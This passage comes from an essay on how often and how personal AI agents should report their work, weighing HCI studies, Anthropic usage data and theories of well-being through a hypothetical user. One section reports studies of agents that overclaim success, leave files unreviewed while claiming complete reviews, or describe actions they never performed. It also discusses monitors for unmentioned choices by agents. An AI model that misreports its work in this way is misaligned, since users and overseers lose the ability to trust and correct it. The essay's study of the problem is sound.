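### A message, a delay or silence

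In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested how people react when an agent actually tells them less, which survey answers and complaints don't show. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 41 people aged 19 to 30 rode as passengers in a simulated self-driving car. At different times they watched the road, did a counting task on a phone with regular breaks, or watched something on the phone without a break.

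Every passenger rode with two versions of the car's voice assistant. The talkative version announced each of six kinds of event as soon as it happened. The researchers had decided in advance that the quieter version would announce one of them at once, delay two by about 20 seconds and skip the other three. After each event, the passengers gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| Event | What the quieter assistant did | Interruption: talkative / quieter | Usefulness: talkative / quieter |
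|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | Spoke at once | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Spoke later | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Later arrival time | Spoke later | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
| Pedestrian crossing | Stayed silent | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Stayed silent | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Mild slowdown | Stayed silent | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

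Averaged over all six events, passengers rated the quieter assistant lower than the talkative one for both interruption (2.14 against 3.71) and usefulness (3.71 against 4.51). The drop in usefulness came entirely from the three events it didn't mention. When it only delayed a message, passengers felt less interrupted and found the message about as useful.

People's ratings of how useful a message was are hard to interpret when they never heard it, and some of the low scores may simply reflect that. Their ratings of how appropriate the assistant's choice was are easier to interpret. They clearly preferred silence for the mild slowdown, by 5.20 to 3.68, but showed no clear preference for the pedestrian or the roadworks, even though they were watching the road and could see both.

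Some passengers wanted a message as confirmation. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." Another saw no need for the assistant to narrate what was obvious through the windscreen. People who had trusted automated vehicles more before the experiment judged the quieter assistant more favourably, and their prior trust correlated strongly (0.79) with how appropriate they found it.

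Both assistants gave the same warning about the emergency vehicle at the same moment, but passengers found it slightly more interrupting when it came from the quieter one. Perhaps a message stands out more when the assistant seldom speaks, which could be an advantage for an urgent warning.

The experiment was short, and all the passengers were young, so its exact figures may not apply to personal agents. But the need for confirmation could well be stronger with such agents. A passenger can see the pedestrian and feel the car brake, while in Watch, Ana sees the same thing whether her agent is checking her accounts or has stopped working. Delay is usually easier for her to accept. Hearing about a paid bill on Sunday instead of Tuesday would do her no harm. One passenger was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely," and that approach would suit most of Ana's errands.

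### Reading a report and missing the mistake

A user who opens a report still has to judge whether the work was right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows its steps in text and screenshots.

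In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer.

Another participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in an online shopping cart, but the cart contained only two. Someone else saw from the agent's record that it wasn't using the official website but didn't act on this, remarking, "I'm just gonna trust it."

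The researchers then tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short explanation with links to evidence, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may account for some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides those steps.

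In the third study, the researchers linked a checklist to the full log and compared this new display with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of which were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came entirely from two correct answers that participants had wrongly rejected with the original display.

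When participants caught an error, they did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271 before. But when they missed one, their average confidence in the wrong answer was higher, at 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64. With so few participants, the true rise could be much smaller. If the rise is real, a better-looking report can make users less likely to recheck an answer without making them any less likely to be wrong.

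The checklist may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand and put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's log recorded as met, even if it had not been. Any summary of an agent's own record can repeat the agent's errors in a more convincing form.

In Refund, Ana might receive a report with a tick beside "Recovered $240 from the shop". If the shop had owed her $300, the report would be true, but she would still miss the $60 shortfall. If the report also showed that the agent had accepted the shop's own calculation, she could question that calculation. Participants in the studies liked seeing the agent's assumptions for much the same reason, and two of them used the assumptions to find errors.

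Checking also takes time. Participants spent nearly four minutes on each answer, with a soft limit of five. At that rate, Ana would need almost 40 minutes to check ten errands, about as much time as the executive coach saved on phone calls to her electric company. Most bills would take less time to check than these research questions. Even so, several participants said they wouldn't put in as much effort in everyday life as they had in the study.

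### From approving every step to stepping in

An agent that asks for approval gives its user a chance to act before anything goes wrong. Anthropic has examined how people use this chance in Claude Code, its programming agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users.

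Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users who approve fewer steps aren't necessarily paying less attention. The company's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. So some of the change may reflect people adjusting their settings as they got to know the product. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

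The pattern may not carry over to personal agents, because users have to be watching an agent to interrupt it. A programmer often has the agent's work on the screen. If Ana stops approving payments as her trust grows, she won't be there to interrupt a bad one. She would need an alert or a later report to find out about it, and by then the agent might already have spent the money.

Requiring approval may protect people less than it seems to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. The company compared people's answers to approval prompts with an automatic check that blocks dangerous actions. 9to5Mac reports that people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check caught 89%. After 50 prompts, people caught only about 5%.

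Anthropic had a commercial reason to favour the automatic check, since it lets the agent work longer without stopping. Paid testers may also take less care than people whose own files are at risk. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over 50 prompts fits Meta's concern that people start approving by reflex. In these cases, a user's answer to the agent's request is weak evidence that she read it.

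Careful readers can also follow an agent more than they realise. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Such work involves choices with more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had ignored the agent and chosen between two equally good options.

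The options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, but it makes a user's agreement weak evidence of what she would have chosen for herself. If Ana's agent writes, "I found two tariffs and recommend the first. Shall I switch?", she may understand the message and say yes, but she would quite possibly have said yes to the other tariff if the agent had recommended it.

### When there are too many messages

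Even users who want to read everything their agents write can run out of time. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic's own workforce that the company published in October 2026. By August, the agents that employees started and directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In sessions where an employee and an agent worked together, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for an answer. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their working week.

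Fortin writes for a company that sells software for managing agents, so he has a reason to emphasise the problem. Few households run as many agents as Anthropic's staff do, but one engineer's complaint applies at home too. The engineer compared the work to babysitting a child who sounds equally alarmed by an unopened juice box and a cut finger.

Suppose Ana's phone makes the same sound for "Electricity bill paid" and "Unfamiliar withdrawal of $200". After thirty payment notices, she may swipe away a withdrawal warning. The agent can record that it sent the warning, but the bank's 60-day limit for reporting the theft still applies.

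How much a message disrupts someone also depends on when it arrives. According to earlier research that Hamid and colleagues review, people interrupted in the middle of a task can take longer, make more errors and feel more annoyed and anxious than people interrupted at a natural break. Systems that wait until someone changes activity can make interruptions feel less burdensome. A ten-second message about a bill could therefore delay Ana by much more than ten seconds if it breaks her concentration, but disrupt her very little if she reads it while waiting for a bus.

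### Reports that people would rather not read

Ana may also leave a report unopened because she expects bad news. In *How People Decide What They Want to Know* (2020), the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that people consider whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will help them understand things they often think about. Each can count for or against knowing, and people may weigh them differently. Someone who cares mostly about her mood might avoid a medical result that another person would want at once because it could guide treatment.

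This account helps explain why many people would leave a log of paid bills unopened. They can't do anything about a bill the agent has paid, and they get little pleasure from the news and learn nothing they care about. The same people might open a message about a refund immediately, even though they can't do much about that either, because it will probably please them.

The choice is harder when the news is bad but useful. A report on what a stronger agent would have got for the broken bicycle in Project Deal might annoy the owner, but it could lead her to choose a better agent. She has to guess how useful the report will be before she reads it, and she could easily be wrong.

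Sometimes it makes sense not to read a report. A cardholder with no spare money may learn from her statement only that she still owes what she owed last month. If she can't pay more, reading it may only upset her. Reading it could be useful if it showed a charge she could dispute, or if she could arrange a cheaper loan. She can't tell whether the statement is useful without opening it, but an agent that had already read it could tell her that there was something she could do.

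A developer who sees only that Ana never opens her reports can't tell why. She might trust the agent, dread what it has found, or have so many other messages that she hasn't noticed the reports.

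## How much should an agent report under each theory?

A developer who wants to send Ana fewer messages has to decide which to drop, and that depends on what each one is for. A report can do four things for Ana.

- Correction: she can fix an error or change her instructions. If the agent tells her it is about to renew the $15 service, she can stop it.
- Feeling: the news may please her, worry her or put her mind at rest, even if she does nothing about it.
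- Awareness: she learns that something she wanted has happened, which some theories count as part of the benefit.
- Authority: the report respects her right to decide about her own affairs, whatever it does for her well-being. If the agent spends more than she allowed, she is entitled to hear about it even if she would love the purchase.

The theories of well-being disagree a good deal about feeling and awareness, but they largely agree about correction, because Ana can spend the money she gets back on whatever is good for her under a given theory. Authority is a separate matter from well-being.

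### When is a correction worth a message?

Let *p* be the chance that the agent has made an error, *L* the loss that Ana could still recover, *c* the chance that she catches the error and acts on it if she gets a report, and *k* the attention cost, which is what reading the report costs her in time and disturbance. For correction alone, the agent should report when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

The left side is what the report saves her on average. Suppose, for illustration, that Ana values her time at $20 an hour, so thirty seconds of reading costs her about $0.17. Suppose also that an error would cost her $40 and she has a 60% chance of catching it. With an error rate of 2%, the report saves 0.02 × $40 × 0.6 = $0.48 on average, so the agent should send it. With an error rate of 0.2%, it saves about $0.05, so the agent should stay silent. The two sides are equal at an error rate of about 0.7%.

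*L* covers only what Ana can still get back. If the agent has bought a nonrefundable ticket, a report can't recover the price. But it may stop the agent from making the same mistake next month, and those savings belong in *L* too.

Assuming that Ana catches 60% of errors in thirty seconds of reading is optimistic. In the experiments on reading reports, people spent nearly four minutes on each answer and still missed almost half of the wrong ones. Four minutes of Ana's time costs $1.33, so a report would be worth checking only if the error rate exceeded about 6%. The rule also leaves out false alarms, in which she undoes something the agent got right.

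The hardest number to find is *p*, because the agent usually has to estimate it. If it thinks its error rate is 0.2% when the true rate is 2%, it will stay silent, and Ana will lose an average of $0.31 each time compared with getting the report. An overconfident agent therefore reports too few of its mistakes.

### Subscription and Bill

In Subscription, the possible error is renewing a service Ana no longer wants. Suppose she hasn't opened it for two months, and the agent estimates a 10% chance that she has lost interest. At the average rate Einav and colleagues estimated, she would lose roughly $83 before she reconsidered on her own. A message is then worth 0.10 × $83 × 0.6, or about $5, which is thirty times what it costs her to read.

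If she replies that she wants to keep the service, the agent shouldn't ask again every month. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that she stops wanting it. Waiting a month to ask risks one payment, so asking now saves an expected 0.01 × $15 × 0.6 = $0.09, which is less than the cost of the message. After two months the chance is about 2% and the expected saving is $0.18, which is just enough to cover that cost.

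An ordinary payment in Bill gives the opposite result. Suppose the agent pays one bill in a thousand twice, and the company would return the extra $120 if Ana asked. A report would save her $0.07 on average, so the agent should say nothing. The calculation excludes the $35 late fee that the agent saved her, because there is nothing for her to correct.

If the bill is for $240, twice the usual amount, and there is a 5% chance that the company has misread the meter, a report is worth $3.60. If the payment fails three days before it is due, the error is certain and Ana can still avoid the $35 fee, so a report is worth $21.

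### What a weekly digest changes

A digest interrupts the user once to report several errands. Suppose the agent completes twenty errands a week, each with a 0.2% chance of a $40 error. Twenty separate messages would take Ana ten minutes, worth $3.33, and save her $0.96 on average. A digest might take twenty seconds to open and three seconds a line to read, or 80 seconds in total, worth $0.44. If she still caught 60% of the errors, it would save her the same $0.96, so an errand that doesn't justify a separate message can still justify a line in a digest.

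But someone who gives each line three seconds will miss more errors. If Ana caught only one error in five, the digest would save her $0.32 and cost her $0.44. It would have to be shorter, or show the doubtful items first, to be worth reading for corrections alone.

Waiting can also reduce *L*. If a shop accepts returns until Friday, Sunday's digest comes too late. The agent therefore has to compare reporting now with both reporting on Sunday and not reporting at all.

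### How long can the news wait?

Researchers at Microsoft worked on this comparison long before there were language-model agents. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, asked when a computer should alert its user to a new email. Their method estimates how fast the message loses value while it goes unread, and how long the user would take to look at it unprompted. Then:

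net value of an alert = loss avoided by reading the message now instead of later − cost of interrupting the user now

Suppose a hotel offers Ana the last room for her holiday, and the offer loses an average of $0.50 in value for each hour she doesn't see it. If she wouldn't otherwise check her messages for four hours, an alert now saves her an average of $2. The alert is worth sending while she waits for a bus, when she would pay $0.17 to avoid the interruption, but not while she is giving a talk, when she would pay $5.

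The method calculates a digest's value by adding up the values of its messages and subtracting a single penalty, which rises with the amount of information. Horvitz and colleagues warn that this can overstate the total because several messages may be about the same thing. In one test, a researcher scored 200 emails for urgency by hand, and the scores correlated strongly (0.9) with the program's. The test used only one person's ratings of three days' mail, so it shows only that the approach can work.

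Attention cost is harder to estimate than urgency because it depends on what the user is doing. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), found that people were comfortable saying how many dollars they would pay to avoid a particular interruption at a particular moment. They also built programs that used a person's computer use, calendar, voice and gaze to predict whether an interruption would be costly. The programs were right 73% of the time for one person and 64% for another, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing that person's most common state. When the researchers tried each person's program on the other, accuracy fell to about 30%. A value of *k* that suits one user may therefore be badly wrong for another.

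A simpler method is to wait briefly for a better moment. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied "bounded deferral", which holds a message until the user is free but never beyond a set limit. Among 113 office workers, busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average. When the researchers replayed a week of email for two people, a four-minute limit would have cut the alerts that arrived while they were busy from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other. All of them worked at office computers, so the delays would differ for someone driving or asleep. Still, very few of Ana's errands would suffer from a four-minute wait, and most of those that couldn't wait until Sunday could wait that long.

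All of this assumes that one program manages her attention. *Jagarin* (2026), which describes an agent that times reminders by what the user would lose by not acting now, points out that twenty companies might each give a customer an agent. Each agent would decide separately when to interrupt her, with no shared limit, so together they could take up her evening even if each judged its own messages worthwhile.

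Some agents follow much cruder rules. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reprints standing instructions for an agent to contact its user when an important email arrives, when a calendar event is less than two hours away, when it finds something interesting, or when it hasn't said anything for more than eight hours. A message sent only because eight hours have passed shows that the agent is still running, but it doesn't correct anything.

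### Deciding when to ask

An agent can also avoid an error by asking before it acts. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) compares the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing, and adds the option of asking the user when the program is unsure. Suppose that cancelling the $15 service saves Ana $15 if she doesn't want it and causes her $45 of trouble if she does. Cancelling is better than doing nothing only if the agent is more than 75% sure that she doesn't want it. But if answering a question takes $0.17 worth of her time, asking is better than cancelling unless the agent is at least 99.6% sure.

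Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have language models make this kind of calculation themselves. The model lists what the user might want and how likely each possibility is. For each question it could ask, it estimates how much better it could act, on average, once it had the answer, and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. If the result for the best question is positive, the model asks it. Otherwise, it acts. If Ana asks for a winter coat, there is a 10% chance that she means one for her brother, and a wrong guess would cost $20 to fix, then asking her is worth $2 before the penalty is subtracted.

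The researchers tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned the competitors for each condition and did not tune their own. In one set of games, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 when each question deducted 0.05 points. It fell short in the two remaining conditions, where the penalty for asking was highest. With a penalty of 0.20 points per question, it scored −0.96, so the user would have been better off if the agent had never asked. The method depends on the model's estimates of what people want, which were less accurate for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals.

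An interruption budget is a blunter approach that limits how many questions an agent may ask. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested limits of one, two and three questions per task on eight language models doing customer-service work for simulated users. They counted each question as one to three units of attention, assigning more units to questions that were hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself.

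| Limit per task | Attention cost saved | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score, but they would have earned much of it without asking anything. Just telling them to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. A version of the value-of-information method, adapted for these tasks, didn't reduce it at all. So the calculation that did well in Dong and colleagues' tests may not transfer easily to longer tasks.

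Zhang and colleagues also found large differences in how well the models asked questions. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-6 Astra gained 31.9 points from an average of 1.6 questions, while the older GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5. When two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, pointless questions were mostly what made one more tiring, and their length mattered little. Checking each question against a record of what the user had already said reduced the attention that questions demanded from users by a further 13%. If the same holds for reports, Ana would mind a long message about a suspicious withdrawal less than a short one about a bill she expected.

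Both studies mainly concern when to ask, and their results apply only partly to reports on finished work. A user usually knows the answer to a question, such as whose coat it is, but when she gets a report she may be unable to judge whether the agent did well, so *c* is lower for reports. There is also less left to save once the agent has acted. A strict limit on reports would be dangerous, because the fourth message of the day might be the one about a theft. *Agon* (2026) describes a system of research agents that separates the two kinds of message. The system notifies its user only at occasional milestones, and asks only when an agent is stuck, keeps failing or faces a major decision.

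### Pleasant reports and true ones

To apply a theory of well-being, we can add a term to the rule for whatever else the theory thinks a report does for Ana:

value of a report = *p* × *L* × *c* + the theory's own term − *k*

For a hedonist, that term is the pleasure or relief the report gives her, less any worry it causes. So a report can be worth sending even when there is nothing to correct. In Refund, she may never spend the $240 if she doesn't know about it, in which case it does her no good. A message could please her that day and lead her to spend the money on a weekend away she enjoys.

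Silence can be unpleasant too. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked office workers to turn off their email notifications for a week. Some checked their email less, but others checked it more. Participants knew that notifications distracted them but still valued knowing what had arrived. If Ana is like the people who checked more, an agent that sends her nothing may take up more of her attention than one that sends a short message every Sunday.

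But a false report can be just as pleasant as a true one. Suppose the agent missed the deadline for claiming a $60 refund from a shop, and nobody can recover the money. The message "All your refunds are up to date" would briefly please Ana, while the truth would annoy her. If she never finds out, and knowing the truth wouldn't change what she does, hedonism implies that the false message is better for her.

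A hedonist has a good practical reply, since an agent that tells pleasant lies will also tell them when Ana could still recover something. In the example with a 2% error rate, hiding every error loses her the $0.48 that an honest report would save, and a few seconds of reassurance are probably not worth that much. Once she catches one lie, she may also stop believing the reports, and then they would no longer reassure her. As with the deceived user, the hedonist can add that a lie may wrong Ana without making her life worse. These replies support honest reporting as a general policy, but hedonism still implies that some individual lies would benefit her.

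Agents already write reports that overstate how well their work went. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims it examined from programming agents overstated success. One agent raised a program's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100.

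These tests involved documents and code, so the rates for household errands could be quite different. Even so, users describe the same fault. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected 679 accounts of agents reporting actions they had never performed. A developer who judged reports by how much they pleased users would probably make this worse.

### Wanting to know and wanting to be left alone

An unrestricted desire theory like Lukas's counts both a user's wish to know and her wish to be left alone. Because frustrated desires count against her, a report that fulfils a wish to know of strength 3 changes that wish's contribution to her welfare from −3 to +3, a gain of 6. If the same report frustrates a wish of strength 2 not to think about errands, that wish's contribution falls from +2 to −2, a loss of 4.

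With those strengths, Ana gains 2 from hearing about the refund. If her wish to know about an ordinary electricity payment has a strength of only 1, she gains 2 from the news and loses 4 from the disturbance, so the agent should leave her alone. How much an agent should report under this theory therefore depends on the user and the subject. If the disturbance already counts as a frustrated wish to be left alone, *k* should cover only the lost time, or the sum will count the disturbance twice.

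In Neighbour, the lifts already benefit Ana on this theory, and a report can benefit her further if she wants to know about them. On Parfit's Success Theory, the news can also benefit her if learning what her agent has done is part of her own life, even though the lifts themselves are not.

A flattering lie does badly under this theory. If the agent sends Ana a false message about the $60, she doesn't get her wish to know the truth, though she thinks she has. The lie also frustrates any wish she has not to be deceived.

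### Reports that arrive too late

On Forrester's view, Ana benefits directly only if she learns of the result while she still wants it, so a report can determine whether she gets all of the direct benefit or none. She gets it if the agent tells her about the lifts in January, while she still hopes that someone is looking after the old man, but not if she finds the log entry three years later, when she no longer cares. An unread message gives her no direct benefit, so a developer who accepted this view would have to count the reports that users read rather than those sent.

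The view gives much less support to reports of routine payments, which Ana seldom wants for their own sake. If she does want some things for their own sake, a weekly digest will usually be soon enough, because few such desires disappear within a week. The digest should also describe each result in terms she recognises, such as "the electricity bill you asked me to handle" rather than a payment reference number.

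Heathwood requires only that Ana believe she has got what she wants, so his theory has the hedonist's problem with pleasant lies. Oddly, if a fulfilled desire benefits her only while she has it in mind, the agent could also benefit her again next week by reminding her of last week's refund. She would soon tire of the reminders, and they would take more of her attention than they were worth, but the first two or three might benefit her on balance, even though most users would consider them advertising.

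### Knowledge worth having

An objective-list theorist who cares more about Ana's general grasp of her finances than about her knowing the date of each payment will favour fewer notices and a longer review, once or twice a year, of which companies she pays, what a normal month costs and what has changed. If her time is worth $20 an hour, half an hour of review costs her $10. Sixty short messages would take as much of her attention, but the review could easily do more to keep her able to run her own affairs.

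Timing matters most where the good requires her to take part. In Birthday, a reminder at breakfast could let her join the exchange with her brother, whereas by the following Sunday she could only learn that the agent had written to him. If he replies that he is having a hospital scan, the agent should tell her at once. The rule still applies, with *L* standing for the damage to their friendship, but nobody can put a sensible dollar figure on that damage. Developers who calculate only in money will tend to treat such a message as less urgent than a $40 error.

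If a theory also requires Ana to endorse a good before it benefits her, the report lets her do so. She might read that the agent wrote to her brother and decide she would rather write to him herself next year.

### What Ana is entitled to hear

Authority needs separate treatment because it can conflict with every calculation so far. Suppose Ana allowed the agent to spend up to $150 on a coat, and it spent $210 on one she loves. She doesn't want anything corrected, and telling her might spoil her pleasure in the coat. The agent should still tell her, because the limit was hers to set, and a human agent would usually have a legal duty to do so.

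*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into its account of how agents should decide. It treats permission as a hard limit that no expected benefit can override. The agent keeps a record of what the user has authorised, and only her verified consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter it. The agent may guess what she would allow, but a guess doesn't count as permission. Although the paper is about intervening in someone's affairs, the point also applies to silence. If Ana never opens her reports, the agent may reasonably suspect that she doesn't want them, but she hasn't agreed to stop receiving them.

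Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, similarly argues that a personal agent should act under a standing permission that its user can withdraw, and should leave a trace of its decisions to hold back. A log based on this principle would record what the agent noticed and chose not to mention, so that Ana could review those omissions later.

Respecting a user's authority can also mean reporting less. If Ana asks to hear nothing about money during a two-week holiday, the agent should comply even when a message would be worth $0.48 to her. It would be sensible for the agent to ask beforehand whether she would still want to be told about theft.

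### One policy for every theory?

The theories might be compatible with a single four-part policy. The agent promptly reports exceptions, such as a failed payment, an unusual amount, a loss that will soon be impossible to recover or anything outside its permissions. It puts other news worth having in a short weekly digest. It keeps a complete log, and Ana controls a setting that decides what goes where. Here is how the first two parts would apply to her six cases.

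| Case | Prompt report | Weekly digest |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | The payment fails, or the amount is unusual | One line with the amount |
| Refund | The shop offers less than it owes and the time to object is short | The amount, and who calculated it |
| Watch | An unfamiliar withdrawal, or the agent loses access to the bank | The date of the last successful check |
| Neighbour | The lifts fall through, or cost more than Ana allowed | A line saying that the lifts are under way |
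| Birthday | A reminder on the day, and any personal news in the reply | Nothing more |
| Subscription | A doubtful renewal falls due before the next digest | Renewals that Ana may no longer want |

Each part has some support. Gluck (2007) found that people were less annoyed by interruptions, and saw more benefit in them, when how noticeable the signal was matched how useful the message was. That favours a noticeable alert for a theft and a quiet one for the digest. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues describe an invented user whose agent announces every change to her social-media posts. Among dozens of updates, she overlooks the important one, which says that a post has been moved to coincide with a sensitive event. They suggest that agents give an overview and let users look into the details. They also suggest that agents report side effects, such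 as opening a credit card to get a cheaper flight, which a report on the flight alone would miss.

Other designers have reached similar arrangements. *Sidekick* (2026) presents a prototype that quietly signals progress while an agent works in the background, then gives the user a structured summary of what it did and changed when she returns. *Calm Agent* (2026) argues that the user should be able to check the state of a task whenever she chooses, and that the agent should make it obvious when it needs her. Both concern people working at a computer, who eventually return to the task. Ana may never return to a bill, so she depends more on the digest.

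The digest also helps with the broken monitor in Watch. If the agent reports only exceptions, Ana can't distinguish a broken monitor from a working one that has found nothing. If she expects a message every Sunday with the date of the last check, she will know something is wrong when the date is old or the message doesn't arrive. She could then be unprotected without knowing it for a week rather than a year.

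The policy is weakest in its exceptions, because the agent has to recognise them. If it accepts the shop's figure of $240 when the shop owes $300, it sees nothing unusual to report. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a test of whether a separate monitor can find important choices that an agent didn't mention to its user, including assumptions it made and instructions it departed from. A good monitor would help, particularly if it worked from the record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's account of them.

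Random checks could find some of the remaining errors. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 errands a year and Ana checks one in fifty, spending four minutes on each, or 80 minutes in total. If 2% of the errands contain an error, her twenty checks have only a one in three chance of including one, and she might miss it. She can't learn much about *p* on her own. A developer or an independent tester who pooled the checks of 10,000 users could estimate *p* quite precisely, and could then set better thresholds for everyone.

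The setting could be modelled on Horvitz and colleagues' email tool, which lets people choose a maximum delay for messages of low, medium and high urgency, and forecasts how many interruptions to expect from each choice. Ana could see that hearing about every payment would mean about twenty messages a week, and choose the digest instead. Her choice may go out of date, as her decision to subscribe did, so the agent should occasionally ask whether it still suits her.

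### Where the theories still disagree

The theories differ most clearly over bad news that nobody can act on. If the deadline for the $60 refund has passed and the agent won't repeat the mistake, a hedonist has no welfare-based reason to report it in Ana's digest. An unrestricted desire theorist would include it if Ana wants to know how her agent performs more than she wants to avoid the annoyance. Someone who values knowledge would give a little weight to her knowing about it. Respect for her authority requires at least a truthful entry in the log and a truthful answer if she asks. The policy can settle this by letting her decide beforehand whether she wants such news, but a hedonist could still think she chose badly for herself.

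The theories also disagree about reporting good news. On Forrester's view, the line about the lifts is close to essential, because Ana doesn't benefit from them unless she is told. On Lukas's view, she has already benefited, and the line matters only if she wants to know. A hedonist would include it because it will probably please her. A list theorist who agrees with Scanlon might think she doesn't benefit whether or not the agent tells her, unless the news led her to visit the old man.

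Even a short digest has a drawback for someone like Ana, who delegated her bills in order to forget them. Under the unrestricted theory, the weekly reminder can count as a loss. A hedonist can also count it as a loss if it makes part of her Sunday less pleasant. A list theorist might still want the digest to include the electricity bill, so that Ana keeps some idea of what electricity costs.

The setting itself is the hardest part to agree on, because it lets Ana turn everything off. Suppose she chooses to hear only about theft, and ten years later she is content, her bills are paid, and she doesn't know which companies she pays. A hedonist would see little wrong with this as long as the agent kept working. An unrestricted desire theorist would say she got the quiet she wanted. On Forrester's view, she has missed some benefits a message could have given her. A list theorist would say she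 has lost an understanding of her own life that was worth a few minutes a week, and could ask the developer to show her a yearly summary by default. If Ana turned that off too, it would be hard to defend overriding her for the sake of her autonomy.
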